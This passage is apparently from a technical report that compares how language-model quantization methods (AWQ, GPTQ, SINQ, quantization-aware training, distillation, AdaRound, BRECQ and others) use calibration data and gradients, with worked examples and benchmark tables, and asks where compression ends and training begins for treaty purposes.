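This only works while the step size stays the same. If you multiplied the 0.08 by 20, it would become 1.60, the largest weight in the group, and the step size for all five weights would rise to 0.23. In OPT-6.7B, Lin and colleagues found that doubling the most important 1% of channels cut perplexity to 11.92, but multiplying them by 4 gave 12.36, because the step size then changed in about a fifth of the groups.

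AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each channel's factor to

s_j = (average size of the activations in channel j)^α

For each layer it tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1, and keeps the one that gives the smallest value of

‖Q(W diag(s)) (diag(s)⁻¹ X) − WX‖

where Q means rounding to the grid. AWQ also clips some of the largest weights, to make the step size finer for the rest.

On Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits, AWQ did better than GPTQ:

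| Llama 2 7B | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 5.73 | 6.66 |
| GPTQ | 5.69 | 6.43 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 |

### Does AWQ avoid regression?

Lin and colleagues write that AWQ "does not rely on any regression" or backpropagation. By contrast, they say GPTQ may overfit the calibration data, fitting the quirks of the sample at the expense of other text.

AWQ does avoid backpropagation, since it needs only forward passes. But GPTQ avoids it too, so the contrast between them depends on the claim that AWQ also avoids regression, which is weaker than it sounds. AWQ minimises the layer reconstruction error, the same quantity that GPTQ minimises. GPTQ squares the error, but squaring doesn't change which α is best. AWQ's search is therefore a least-squares fit with one free coefficient, α, found by trial and error.

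Lin and colleagues avoided gradients for practical reasons. Rounding isn't differentiable, and they found that methods using approximate gradients didn't converge reliably, so they kept the search stable by limiting it to a single exponent.

Still, the claim reflects a real difference in how much the fit can do. OPT-6.7B has 192 linear layers in its Transformer blocks, and choosing one of 20 exponents for each yields only about 100 bytes of information. The channel averages add more, but they can only make the grid finer or coarser for a whole channel at a time. Clipping aside, each weight is still rounded to the nearest value on the rescaled grid.

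GPTQ can round a weight to a value other than the nearest one to compensate for an error elsewhere. In the earlier example with two weights of 0.4, GPTQ stored the second as 1 or 0 depending on how the two inputs were correlated. If all the inputs are equally large, AWQ rounds both weights to 0 whatever the correlation, because it scales every channel by the same amount and the step size grows by the same factor.

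AWQ also seems to need less data than GPTQ. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, it reached a better perplexity with 16 calibration sequences than GPTQ did with 192. It is harder to say whether AWQ is less sensitive to the choice of text, because neither method's results change much at ordinary settings. Jiang, Chen and Tian added test-style questions to the calibration text for six models in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026). At 3 bits, average accuracy changed by −0.04 points with AWQ and +0.23 with GPTQ, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

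### A ladder of data dependence

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to rank quantization methods by what they need. Level 1 methods need neither data nor backpropagation, Level 2 methods need only data, and Levels 3 and 4 need both. SmoothQuant, AWQ and GPTQ would all be at Level 2, so the ranking doesn't capture most of the differences between them.

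The methods can be ranked more finely by how many numbers the calibration data can set. The table gives this count for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights.

| Method | What it takes from the data | Numbers the data can set |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Nothing | 0 |
| Static activation range | Largest activation in the layer | 1 |
| SmoothQuant | Largest activation in each channel | 4,096, plus one α for the whole model |
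| AWQ | Average activation size in each channel, and the output error for 20 values of α | 4,096, plus one α for the layer |
| GPTQ | Products of every pair of inputs, summed over all tokens | About 8.4 million |

GPTQ's table has 16.8 million entries, but only about half of them are independent because the table is symmetric (inputs 3 and 7 give the same sum as inputs 7 and 3). GPTQ therefore takes about one number from the data for every two weights, while SmoothQuant and AWQ take one for every 4,096 weights.

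A static activation range, reportedly all that NVIDIA's tool calibrates, leaves the stored weights unchanged.

The counts are upper limits, since rounding throws away much of what the data supplies. AWQ's count also leaves out clipping and understates the information that goes into choosing α. AWQ's output error depends on the correlations between inputs, as GPTQ's does, but in AWQ that information can only select one of 20 options.

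Liu and colleagues describe a method between these rungs that uses only the diagonal of the Hessian to decide where to clip the weights. The diagonal has one entry per channel, so it would supply 4,096 numbers. If you replace the Hessian with the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the method no longer uses the data and just minimises the error in the weights.

Developers can also combine these methods. On an OPT model with 2.7 billion weights, quantized to 2 bits, applying AWQ before GPTQ gave a perplexity of 25.70, compared with 28.15 for GPTQ alone. This combination belongs on GPTQ's rung or slightly above it.

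### Methods that need no data

Like round-to-nearest, data-free methods use no calibration data, although some are much more elaborate. Nagel and colleagues rescaled pairs of neighbouring layers in image models, much as SmoothQuant does, but they balanced one layer's weights against the next layer's weights, so they needed no activations. They also estimated the average input to each layer from statistics that the batch normalization layers in many image models store during training.

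Other methods rotate the numbers instead of rescaling them. A rotation mixes the channels, which spreads an outlier across all of them, and a matching rotation of the weights cancels the first rotation. The developer doesn't have to know where the outliers were. *SoloQ* (2026) uses rotation to quantize the weights and activations of diffusion language models to 4 bits without calibration, and it matches or beats several methods that use calibration data. *ApexQuant* (Fristrup, Pandey and Kariryaa, 2026) applies a fresh random rotation to the remaining rounding error and then quantizes that error as well. At 4 bits, it comes within a few percent of full precision.

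A data-free method can still use gradient descent. In *EasyQuant*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) leave the largest weights (under 1% of them) unrounded and choose the grid for the rest by gradient descent. The loss is the squared difference between the old weights and the new ones, so the calculation uses no text. They call the method "training-free", even though it takes 100 gradient steps for BLOOM models and 500 for LLaMA. A treaty that defined training by its use of gradient descent could cover EasyQuant but not GPTQ, even though GPTQ uses far more information from outside the model.

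SINQ recovers part of what AWQ measures without using calibration text. In *SINQ*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of a channel's weights predicts the average size of its activations well, which is the statistic AWQ collects. They attribute this to training, in which each update to a weight is proportional to the activation that reached it, so the weights retain information about the activations. SINQ uses this information to approximate the channel scales.

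| Perplexity on WikiText2 | Qwen3-14B, 3 bits | Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | Qwen3-32B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.64 | 16.67 | 7.60 |
| Round-to-nearest | 10.50 | 18.74 | 8.92 |
| GPTQ | 9.54 | 19.70 | 7.80 |
| AWQ | not reported | 16.90 | 7.79 |
| SINQ | 9.33 | 17.14 | 7.74 |

SINQ beats GPTQ in all three columns and is close to AWQ in the two where both appear. If the weights alone can supply most of AWQ's benefit, much of what AWQ takes from the calibration text was already in the model. But adding AWQ's calibration to SINQ improved perplexity further in most of the tests, and Muller and colleagues conclude that real data still provides extra information.

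### Calibration with made-up data

Some developers use synthetic calibration data, often because the original training data is private. For image models, He, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Zero-shot Network Quantization*, used gradient descent to build images that would reproduce the model's stored batch normalization statistics. The gradient descent adjusted the pixels while the model's weights stayed frozen. The approach is still in use, as in *Calibrate in Context* (2026), which quantizes image models with pools of a few hundred synthetic images.

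Language models don't have batch normalization, but they can generate their own calibration text. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) had each model do this from only its start-of-text marker. For some models, they also restricted the first word to a list of common English words. As a cruder alternative, they tried tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The table shows average accuracy at 4 bits, in percent.

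| Calibration data | Gemma 2B | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| AWQ, web text | 59.5 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| AWQ, model's own text | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| AWQ, random tokens | 59.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| GPTQ, web text | 58.7 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| GPTQ, model's own text | 59.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| GPTQ, random tokens | 57.9 | 64.3 | 66.0 |

Calibrating on the model's own text works about as well as calibrating on web text, and random tokens worsen results by less than a point in every column. *DuQuant* (2024), which also tested random tokens, suggests that this is because outliers come mostly from the model's structure rather than its input. OPT is an exception. When Paglieri and colleagues calibrated with random punctuation, OPT-6.7B got markedly worse while the newer models hardly changed.

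Using synthetic data changes where the information comes from, but not how much a method takes from its calibration data. GPTQ run on random tokens still fills a table of 8.4 million numbers and uses them to help choose the weights. With web text, part of the information comes from outside the model. If the model generates the text from its start marker, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the procedure and some random numbers.

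*Rethinking Post-Training Quantization* (Ghaffari, Younesian and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the activations with "pseudo activations", defined so that XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. All the inputs are then equally large and uncorrelated. With such a matrix, GPTQ would reduce to plain round-to-nearest.

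## How does quantization-aware training differ?

Quantization-aware training (QAT) is gradient descent with the rounding built in. Unlike with GPTQ, SmoothQuant and AWQ, the developer keeps training the model, backward passes included, while it computes with rounded weights. The training can then correct some of the damage that the rounding does. (Some methods sold as post-training quantization use gradients too.)

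### The training loop

A QAT program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, often called the master weight, alongside the rounded value. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, describe the usual loop:

1. Round each high-precision copy to the nearest grid value.
2. Run a batch of text through the model with the rounded weights.
3. Compute the loss.
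4. Run the backward pass to get a gradient for each rounded weight.
5. Use that gradient to update the high-precision copy.
6. Repeat with the next batch.

After training, the developer discards the copies and keeps the rounded weights. Many versions also round the activations, and some train the grid's step size along with the weights.

Step 5 involves a trick, because gradient descent with the true gradients would never move any weight. The loss depends on a copy only through its rounded value. If the grid is the whole numbers, raising a copy from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the rounded weight at 0, so the loss stays the same and the true gradient is zero. The same is true everywhere except at points like 0.5, where the rounded value jumps and no gradient exists.

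The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating rounding, during the backward pass only, as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The gradient for the rounded weight then goes straight to the copy:

new copy = old copy − (learning rate × gradient at the rounded weight)

Quantization-aware training updates a full-precision copy of each weight using the ordinary training rule, except that it measures the gradient at the rounded weight instead of at the copy. If a copy lies outside the range of the quantization grid, the usual version of the method sets its gradient to zero.

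### One weight by hand

Suppose a layer has one weight, 0.4, and the grid is the whole numbers. The input is always 1, so the output equals the rounded weight. Let the loss be half the squared difference between the output and 0.7. The gradient is then the output minus 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes like this:

| Step | High-precision copy | Rounded weight | Gradient | Change to the copy |
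|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.07 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.03 |

The first update changes the copy but not the model's output. The second update takes the copy past 0.5, so the rounded weight changes from 0 to 1. Without the copy, the weight would stay at 0, because the program would add 0.07 to 0 and round the result back to 0 every time.

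The table also shows a weakness of the method. An output of 1 is closer to 0.7 than 0 is, so the weight should stay at 1. But the gradient at 1 pushes the copy back down, and by step 5 the weight has returned to the worse value. Song and colleagues report that weights near a threshold often flip back and forth like this at very low bit-widths, which makes training unstable. Some methods damp the flipping, and others freeze weights one by one during training.

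There is still no full theory of why the straight-through estimator works. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PARQ*, object to calling it an approximate gradient, because the exact derivative is known to be zero almost everywhere. They suggest treating the full-precision copy of each weight as a running total of past gradients; the weight changes its grid value once the total is large enough. They also show that the estimator is the limiting case of a method that rounds softly at first and harder as training goes on, and they prove that this method converges for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. The proof doesn't cover language models, because a neural network's loss isn't convex.

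GPTQ also shifts weights before rounding them, but it calculates each shift directly from the inputs to one layer. In QAT, the shift builds up over thousands of small updates, and each update depends on the output of the whole model.

QAT also differs from low-precision training, which aims to make the training itself faster. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, explain that low-precision training quantizes the gradients as well, while QAT leaves them in high precision. The two share some problems. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes training a model with about 20 billion weights in a 4-bit format. Its final loss was 0.014 higher than that of a 16-bit run, and suppressing the flipping of weights closed half of the gap.

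### Training on the data or on the original model

The loop above works with any loss. The developer can use an external target, such as the next word in a text or a reward for a correct answer. Or the developer can use a fidelity target and train the quantized model to give the same probabilities as the original. The second option is called quantization-aware distillation (QAD). Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the original model, and the usual loss is the KL divergence:

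KL = sum over all possible next tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the quantized model's.

Suppose the original model gives "mat" a probability of 70%, "sofa" 20% and "floor" 10% after "The cat sat on the", and the training text continues with "sofa". The next-word loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the quantized model gives "sofa", so the loss keeps falling until q reaches 100%. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is zero when the quantized model also gives 70%, 20% and 10%, whichever word comes next in the text.

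Without the grid, the student would start as an exact copy of the original. Distillation, like GPTQ, would not change it because the loss would already be zero, but training it to predict the next word still would. QAT with an external target like the next word is therefore ordinary training that happens to produce low-precision weights.

Xin and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how much this matters. They quantized Llama Nemotron Super V1, a model with 49 billion weights, to NVFP4. They trained it both ways on about 0.3 billion tokens from its own fine-tuning data and compared the results on held-out text.

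| Model | KL divergence from the original | Next-word loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 0 | 0.408 |
| Trained on the next word | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| Distilled from the original | 0.004 | 0.416 |

The first method matches the original's next-word loss to three decimal places, but the KL divergence shows that it produced a noticeably different model. Xin and colleagues describe QAT as "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage", post-training being the stages after a model's main training run that turn it from a text predictor into something like an assistant. Distillation had a slightly higher next-word loss, but the model stayed almost identical to the original.

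An extra stage of training can also undo earlier ones. AceReason Nemotron, with 7 billion weights, got much of its skill in maths and programming from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Xin and colleagues trained the quantized version on the example answers the model had learned from before reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME 2025, a maths contest, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

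| AceReason Nemotron 7B | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| 4 bits, post-training quantization | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| 4 bits, trained on the next word | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| 4 bits, distilled from the original | 62.0 | 53.3 |

Training the model to predict the next word was worse than not training it, probably because it pulled the model back towards the older answers. But on a vision-language model with only one fine-tuning stage, the two kinds of training did about equally well, and post-training quantization had done little damage.

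With distillation, the text matters much less. When Xin and colleagues distilled AceReason using only programming data, it scored 62.0 on AIME 2025, the same as with both maths and programming data. Distilling it on random tokens gave 60.0 on AIME 2025 and 68.6 on AIME 2024, where post-training quantization had scored 69.4. Training a model to predict random tokens would presumably wreck it, but in distillation the text only determines which inputs the two models are compared on, and the correct answers come from the original model.

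However, distillation aims to reproduce the original model only if the original is the teacher. A developer could run the same program with a stronger teacher and add abilities the original never had, so a treaty that exempted distillation would have to specify the teacher. Xin and colleagues tried a 12-billion-weight teacher on a 9-billion-weight model. This worked slightly worse than using the model's own original as the teacher, perhaps because imitating a different model takes more data.

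The NVIDIA procedure also leaks a little information from an external target, the benchmark scores. For each run, the researchers took the ten saved versions with the lowest loss on held-out data and kept the one with the best average benchmark score. Choosing one version out of ten adds only about 3 bits of information.

### How many tokens it takes

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta made the most systematic comparison across bit-widths in *ParetoQ*. They first trained a small model with 125 million weights on a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, varying when they switched from ordinary training to QAT. At almost every bit-width, the best split was about 90% ordinary training and 10% QAT. Using QAT from the start was worse, and so was rounding at the end without any QAT.

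They then measured how long QAT kept helping finished models. They also measured how far the weights moved, by dividing the total size of the changes by the total size of the original weights.

| Bit-width | Gains level off near | Weights move by | Name for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 bits | 10 billion tokens | 10–20% | "compensation" |
| 2 bits and below | 30 billion tokens | about 40% | "reconstruction" |

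Liu, Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that at 3 or 4 bits a weight only has to move among nearby grid values to make up for the rounding, while at 2 bits and below the model has to form new internal representations. If they're right, QAT at 2 bits is closer to learning than QAT at 4 bits is, even with the same loss and the same program.

The weight changes are weaker evidence for this than they look, because coarse rounding changes weights a lot even without training. In the first worked example, rounding five weights to 4 bits changed them by 7% on this measure. Rounding the same weights to 2 bits changes them by 46%. If the 40% was measured on the rounded weights instead of the high-precision copies, much of it could be due to rounding alone. The token counts are better evidence, because the model trained on three times as many tokens before it stopped improving.

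Either way, QAT uses far more data than calibration. Ten billion tokens is about 38,000 times GPTQ's usual sample of 262,144 tokens, and 30 billion is about 114,000 times. QAT also needs a backward pass on every token. In the Meta experiments, the 3-bit and 4-bit runs updated the weights 40,000 times, and the lower-bit runs 120,000 times.

In return, developers get a usable model at 2 bits. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy averaged over five common-sense tests on which guessing would score about 35%.

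| Llama 3 8B at 2 bits | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 74.6 | 6.15 |
| Round-to-nearest | 35.7 | about 1.2 million |
| GPTQ | 35.9 | about 160 |
| EfficientQAT | 65.5 | 9.6 |
| ParetoQ | 71.2 | 8.0 |

GPTQ did much better at 2 bits in the G2PTQ experiments described earlier, so it failed here partly because a whole row of weights shares one scale, which makes quantization harder. AQLM, a post-training method that rounds weights in groups instead of one at a time, reached an accuracy of 64.1. There is still a gap between post-training methods and QAT at 2 bits, but it is smaller than it looks from GPTQ's result alone.

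The 10% rule hasn't held up as well as the rest. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, fitted results from 757 QAT runs at Apple and found that the best share for QAT grows with the length of training. A model that has trained for longer is harder to quantize, so it needs more QAT. Their formula is

best QAT share = exp(−6.73 ÷ ln S)

where S is the total number of training tokens divided by the size of the quantized model in bytes. For a model with a billion weights at 4 bits, which takes up half a billion bytes, this gives:

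| Total training tokens | S | Best QAT share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 200 | 28% |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 | 41% |

The formula's predictions were off by about 9 percentage points on average. It gives about 40% instead of 10% for Meta's 4-bit experiment. The two groups used different models and training settings, so it's hard to say why their results disagree. Getting the share wrong matters most at the lowest bit-widths. Dremov and colleagues estimate that at 1 bit, the best split can reach the same loss as a 10% split with about half the tokens, while at 6 bits the difference is small.

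They also tried starting QAT before ordinary training had finished. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, then raise it again for QAT. Doing QAT while the learning rate was being lowered saved the equivalent of 2% to 14% of the tokens at 4 bits. This approach never produces a finished high-precision model, so the quantized model has no original to reproduce.

QAT at 2 bits still takes billions of tokens in late 2026. *A Continuous Relaxation of Quantization-Aware Training* (Bhardwaj, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bit-width gradually from 4 to 2 during training, sometimes raising it temporarily so that the model doesn't get stuck. They report average accuracy up to 7.7% better than leading QAT methods on language tasks, using 10 billion tokens per model. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, this took 361 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. GPTQ quantized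 a model more than 20 times that size in 21 minutes on one older GPU.

### Released models made this way

Several developers have released models trained for low precision. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which contain sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which run for each token. Developers most want to shrink the experts, because they hold most of the weights and so take up most of the memory.

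| Model | Low-precision weights | Length of QAT | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 4 or 8 bits | About 5,000 steps | Original model's probabilities |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Experts, 4.25 bits | Part of post-training | Not given separately |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Experts, 4 bits | Part of post-training | Not disclosed |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models | Most layers, 4 bits | 0.5 to 6 billion tokens | Original model's probabilities |
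| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Experts, 4 bits | Part of post-training | Rewards and other models' outputs |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 2 to 4 bits | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (2026) | 4 bits | Separate final stage | Original model's outputs |

Google has disclosed the most about Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning each model, typically for 5,000 steps, on data that matched its earlier training, with the original model's probabilities as the target. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) reports that this cut the increase in perplexity from 4-bit rounding by 54%. The largest model shrank from 54 GB to 14.1 GB. Google calls this quantization-aware training, but NVIDIA would call it distillation, so readers can't infer the training target from the name a developer uses.

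Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formats and sizes but not the training steps or target. The smallest model shrank from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB, partly because some parts of it use only 2 bits, according to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) gives more detail about QAT for a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers for search. The team had previously applied QAT during fine-tuning, but moved it to a separate final stage that distills from a frozen copy of the finished model. This took fewer resources and, on some tests, brought the quantized model closer to the original.

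The other approach builds the rounding into post-training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company post-trained both models with their expert weights in MXFP4. The experts hold more than 90% of the weights, so the larger model, with 117 billion weights, fits on one 80 GB GPU. The post-training included reinforcement learning on coding, maths and science problems. The card gives no separate token count for quantization.

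Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights. The Kimi team found that quantization often makes models much worse if they write out long reasoning before answering, so it applied QAT during post-training, which roughly doubled the model's writing speed. All the published benchmark scores are for the 4-bit version. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, has since published its own version of the whole procedure.

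*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the clearest technical account. The training program keeps 32-bit copies of the expert weights, rounds them to 4 bits for the forward pass and sends the gradients straight back to the copies, as in the loop above. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers with true 4-bit weights, so that it behaves in training as it will for users. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialist models into the final model. This distillation has an external target, because the teachers were trained to be good at particular subjects and the student was meant to learn their skills.

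These models have no compression step that a treaty could exempt. The same updates that trained DeepSeek-V4 to solve problems also fitted its weights to the 4-bit grid. Gemma 3's 5,000 steps are easier to separate, since they came after the model was finished and aimed to stay faithful to it. But the developer still runs gradient descent on the whole model, with software that could as easily train it on something new. In Gemma's *Quantization Aware Training (QAT)* tutorial, switching from ordinary fine-tuning to QAT takes a single change to the training program.

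## Which post-training methods use gradients after all?

Many methods called post-training quantization use gradient descent. The label refers to how little retraining a method needs. *BRECQ* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2021) defines post-training quantization as quantizing a network "without end-to-end retraining", and Frantar and colleagues describe it as taking a few thousand samples and a few hours. A method can fit both descriptions and still take thousands of gradient steps.

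The methods differ in whether they backpropagate through one layer, one block of layers or the whole model. They also differ in which numbers they adjust and in whether they use a fidelity target (the original model's outputs) or an external one.

### AdaRound

AdaRound uses gradient descent to decide whether each weight rounds up or down. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) motivated it in *Up or Down?* with an experiment on ResNet-18, an image model, in which they rounded only the first layer to 4 bits. Round-to-nearest cut the model's accuracy from 69.68% to 52.29%. They then rounded the same layer 100 times, choosing up or down partly at random for each weight. Of these versions, 48 beat round-to-nearest, and the best reached 63.06%.

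To search for a good combination, AdaRound gives each weight a number h between 0 and 1:

new weight = step size × (whole number below + h)

An h of 0 rounds the weight down and an h of 1 rounds it up. During the search h can take any value in between, so the weight moves smoothly and has an ordinary gradient. AdaRound therefore doesn't need the straight-through estimator that quantization-aware training (QAT) relies on. The loss is

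layer reconstruction error + λ × sum of (1 − |2h − 1|^β)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. That term is a penalty, which is zero when h is 0 or 1 and largest when h is 0.5. At first β is large, which makes the penalty almost flat except near the two ends, so h can move freely. The program then lowers β until every h settles at 0 or 1.

Suppose two weights, 0.45 and 0.3, must be rounded to whole numbers, with the input correlation of 0.8 from the earlier GPTQ example. The penalty pulls both weights towards 0, and it pulls harder on the 0.3 because it is further from 0.5. As the second weight falls, the reconstruction error pushes the first one up to compensate. Once the first weight passes 0.5, the penalty pulls it the rest of the way to 1. The result, 1 and 0, has an error of 0.13, compared with 0.51 for rounding both weights to 0. If GPTQ started with the first weight, it would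 store 0 and 1, with an error of 0.19, because it fixes the first weight before it rounds the second.

Nagel and colleagues used 1,024 unlabelled images and 10,000 gradient steps. Quantizing all of ResNet-18 took ten minutes on one gaming GPU. They also tried to solve the same layer-by-layer problem without gradients, by sampling many combinations of roundings and concentrating on the best ones.

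| ResNet-18, all layers at 4 bits | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.68 |
| Round-to-nearest | 23.99 |
| Sampling, no gradients | 65.83 |
| AdaRound, same objective | 66.56 |
| AdaRound, final version | 68.60 |

Gradient descent did slightly better than sampling, but was mainly useful because it was faster, as sampling took several hours. Most of the final version's further gain came from matching the original outputs while using inputs from the already quantized layers. GPTAQ and Qronos later added the same correction to GPTQ.

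AdaRound's basic version and GPTQ find the weights in different ways, but they fit them to the same statistics of the data. Nagel and colleagues point out that a program could sum the products of every pair of inputs in advance and optimise AdaRound's rounding from those sums alone. These are the same sums that GPTQ uses.

Nagel and colleagues write in their abstract that AdaRound doesn't require fine-tuning. In their conclusion they say, more precisely, that it doesn't require "end-to-end fine-tuning", which would send gradients through the whole network.

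### AdaQuant, BRECQ and ZeroQuant

AdaQuant also works on one layer at a time, but it lets a weight move to any grid value instead of only the two nearest. It tunes the step sizes for the weights and activations as well. Hubara, Nahshan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Post Training Neural Quantization*, minimise

‖WX − Q(W + V) Q(X)‖²

where Q rounds to the grid and V holds the adjustments to the weights. The target is again the original layer's output, so the calibration images need no labels.

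This extra freedom makes overfitting more of a concern. Hubara and colleagues estimate how much data a layer needs by counting equations. If a layer has 4,096 inputs, each output has 4,096 weights to fit, and each sample supplies one equation. With far fewer than 4,096 samples, many different sets of weights would fit them perfectly and could fail on other data. GPTQ usually uses 262,144 tokens, which is 64 times 4,096. An image model can use very few images because its layers apply the same weights at many positions in each image. AdaQuant didn't overfit even when Hubara and colleagues gave it a single image.

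Hubara and colleagues offer two versions of their full procedure. The "light" version has no backward pass, so it can run on chips built only for inference. The "advanced" version adds AdaQuant. A developer can finish with a short round of distillation, in which gradients pass through the whole network but change only its biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. Hubara and colleagues trained only the biases to avoid overfitting the small calibration set.

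BRECQ optimises the rounding of several layers together. It splits an image model into blocks and tunes each block for 20,000 steps on 1,024 images, so that the block's final output stays close to that of the original block. An error inside the block doesn't matter if a later layer in the same block cancels it.

BRECQ also gives more weight to errors in a block's outputs that have a larger effect on the whole network's loss. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each output, squares it, and multiplies the squared error in that output by the result. The squared gradient is an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a change. Computing it requires a backward pass from the network's final output, while the tuning itself sends gradients only through the block. *FIMA-Q* (2025), which describes a later method for Transformer-based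 image models, criticises BRECQ's squared gradients as inaccurate. FIMA-Q instead uses gradients of the KL divergence between the original and quantized models' predictions.

Tuning a block's layers together works better than tuning them separately, but tuning the whole network at once on so few images did much worse than tuning it block by block. In *BRECQ*, ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights reached 66.39% accuracy when tuned in blocks and only 54.15% when tuned as a whole, because the whole network overfitted the sample. A developer with a small calibration set therefore has a practical reason to keep the gradients within each block.

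Even so, the calibration can look much like ordinary training. The code that Li and colleagues released can spread the work over several GPUs, which must exchange gradients to stay synchronized. In their example, gradient descent raises the accuracy of ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights from 0.14% to 66.3%.

*ZeroQuant* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi et al., 2022) extended this approach to language models, calling it "layer-by-layer knowledge distillation", although each "layer" is a whole Transformer block. The original block is the teacher and its quantized copy is the student. Both receive the same input, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between their outputs. Because only one block trains at a time, this takes much less memory than distilling the whole model.

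Yao and colleagues ran 1,600 steps on GPT-style models, each using eight passages of 2,048 tokens. The total was about 26 million tokens, a hundred times GPTQ's usual sample. For a model with 350 million weights, this took 1.1 hours on one GPU, about 0.03% of the original training's GPU time. The results below are for that model with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

| Training text | Perplexity |
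|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.5 |
| None (quantized, no distillation) | 92.1 |
| Random tokens | 40.6 |
| Wikipedia | 30.4 |
| The model's own training data | 31.1 |

As in the whole-model distillation described earlier, the targets come from the teacher, so even random tokens undid most of the damage. Real text still worked better, but it didn't have to be the original training data.

### AutoRound, OmniQuant, SpinQuant, EfficientQAT and PV-Tuning

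Later methods for language models mostly build on the same ideas. AutoRound, which Cheng, Zhang and colleagues at Intel introduced in 2023, resembles AdaRound applied to a Transformer block. It adds an adjustable offset of up to half a step to each weight before rounding, and tunes the offsets and the range of the grid to match the original block's output. AutoRound uses only the sign of each gradient, so every offset moves by the same amount at each step. This suits the problem because the offsets have a small, known range, and 200 steps per block are usually enough. The calibration data is a few hundred passages of text.

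OmniQuant (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original weights frozen and uses gradient descent to choose where to clip them and how to rescale the channels. SmoothQuant and AWQ make such choices with simple formulas and a short search. OmniQuant matches the outputs of one block at a time on 128 passages, as many as GPTQ uses, but goes through them about 20 times. Quantizing the Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights, took 1 to 16 hours on one GPU.

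SpinQuant, which Meta researchers published in 2024, learns how to rotate the activations and weights before rounding. Some random rotations scored up to 13 percentage points higher than others on reasoning tests, so the researchers trained the rotations, using 100 gradient steps and 800 passages from WikiText2. The gradients cross the whole model, and the loss measures how well the quantized model predicts the true next word.

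SpinQuant therefore has an external target, but it can learn little from it. A matching rotation cancels each learned rotation, as with the data-free rotations described earlier, so training can only change the rounding errors. A method that used the same loss to adjust the weights directly could teach the model something new.

EfficientQAT (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of target. Its first stage trains all the weights and step sizes, one block at a time, to match the original block's outputs. The second stage freezes the stored whole numbers and trains only the step sizes, using gradients through the whole model and the true next word as the target. Each stage uses 4,096 passages, about 8 million tokens in the first and 17 million in the second. Quantizing a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights to 2 bits took 41 hours on one GPU.

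The second stage changes far fewer numbers than full QAT, because each step size covers a whole group of weights. But changing a step size rescales every weight in the group, so the model's outputs can still move away from the original's. Chen, Shao and colleagues also used this stage for instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers so that it learns to follow requests. A developer could use the same procedure to repair rounding damage or to teach the model new behaviour, depending on the training text.

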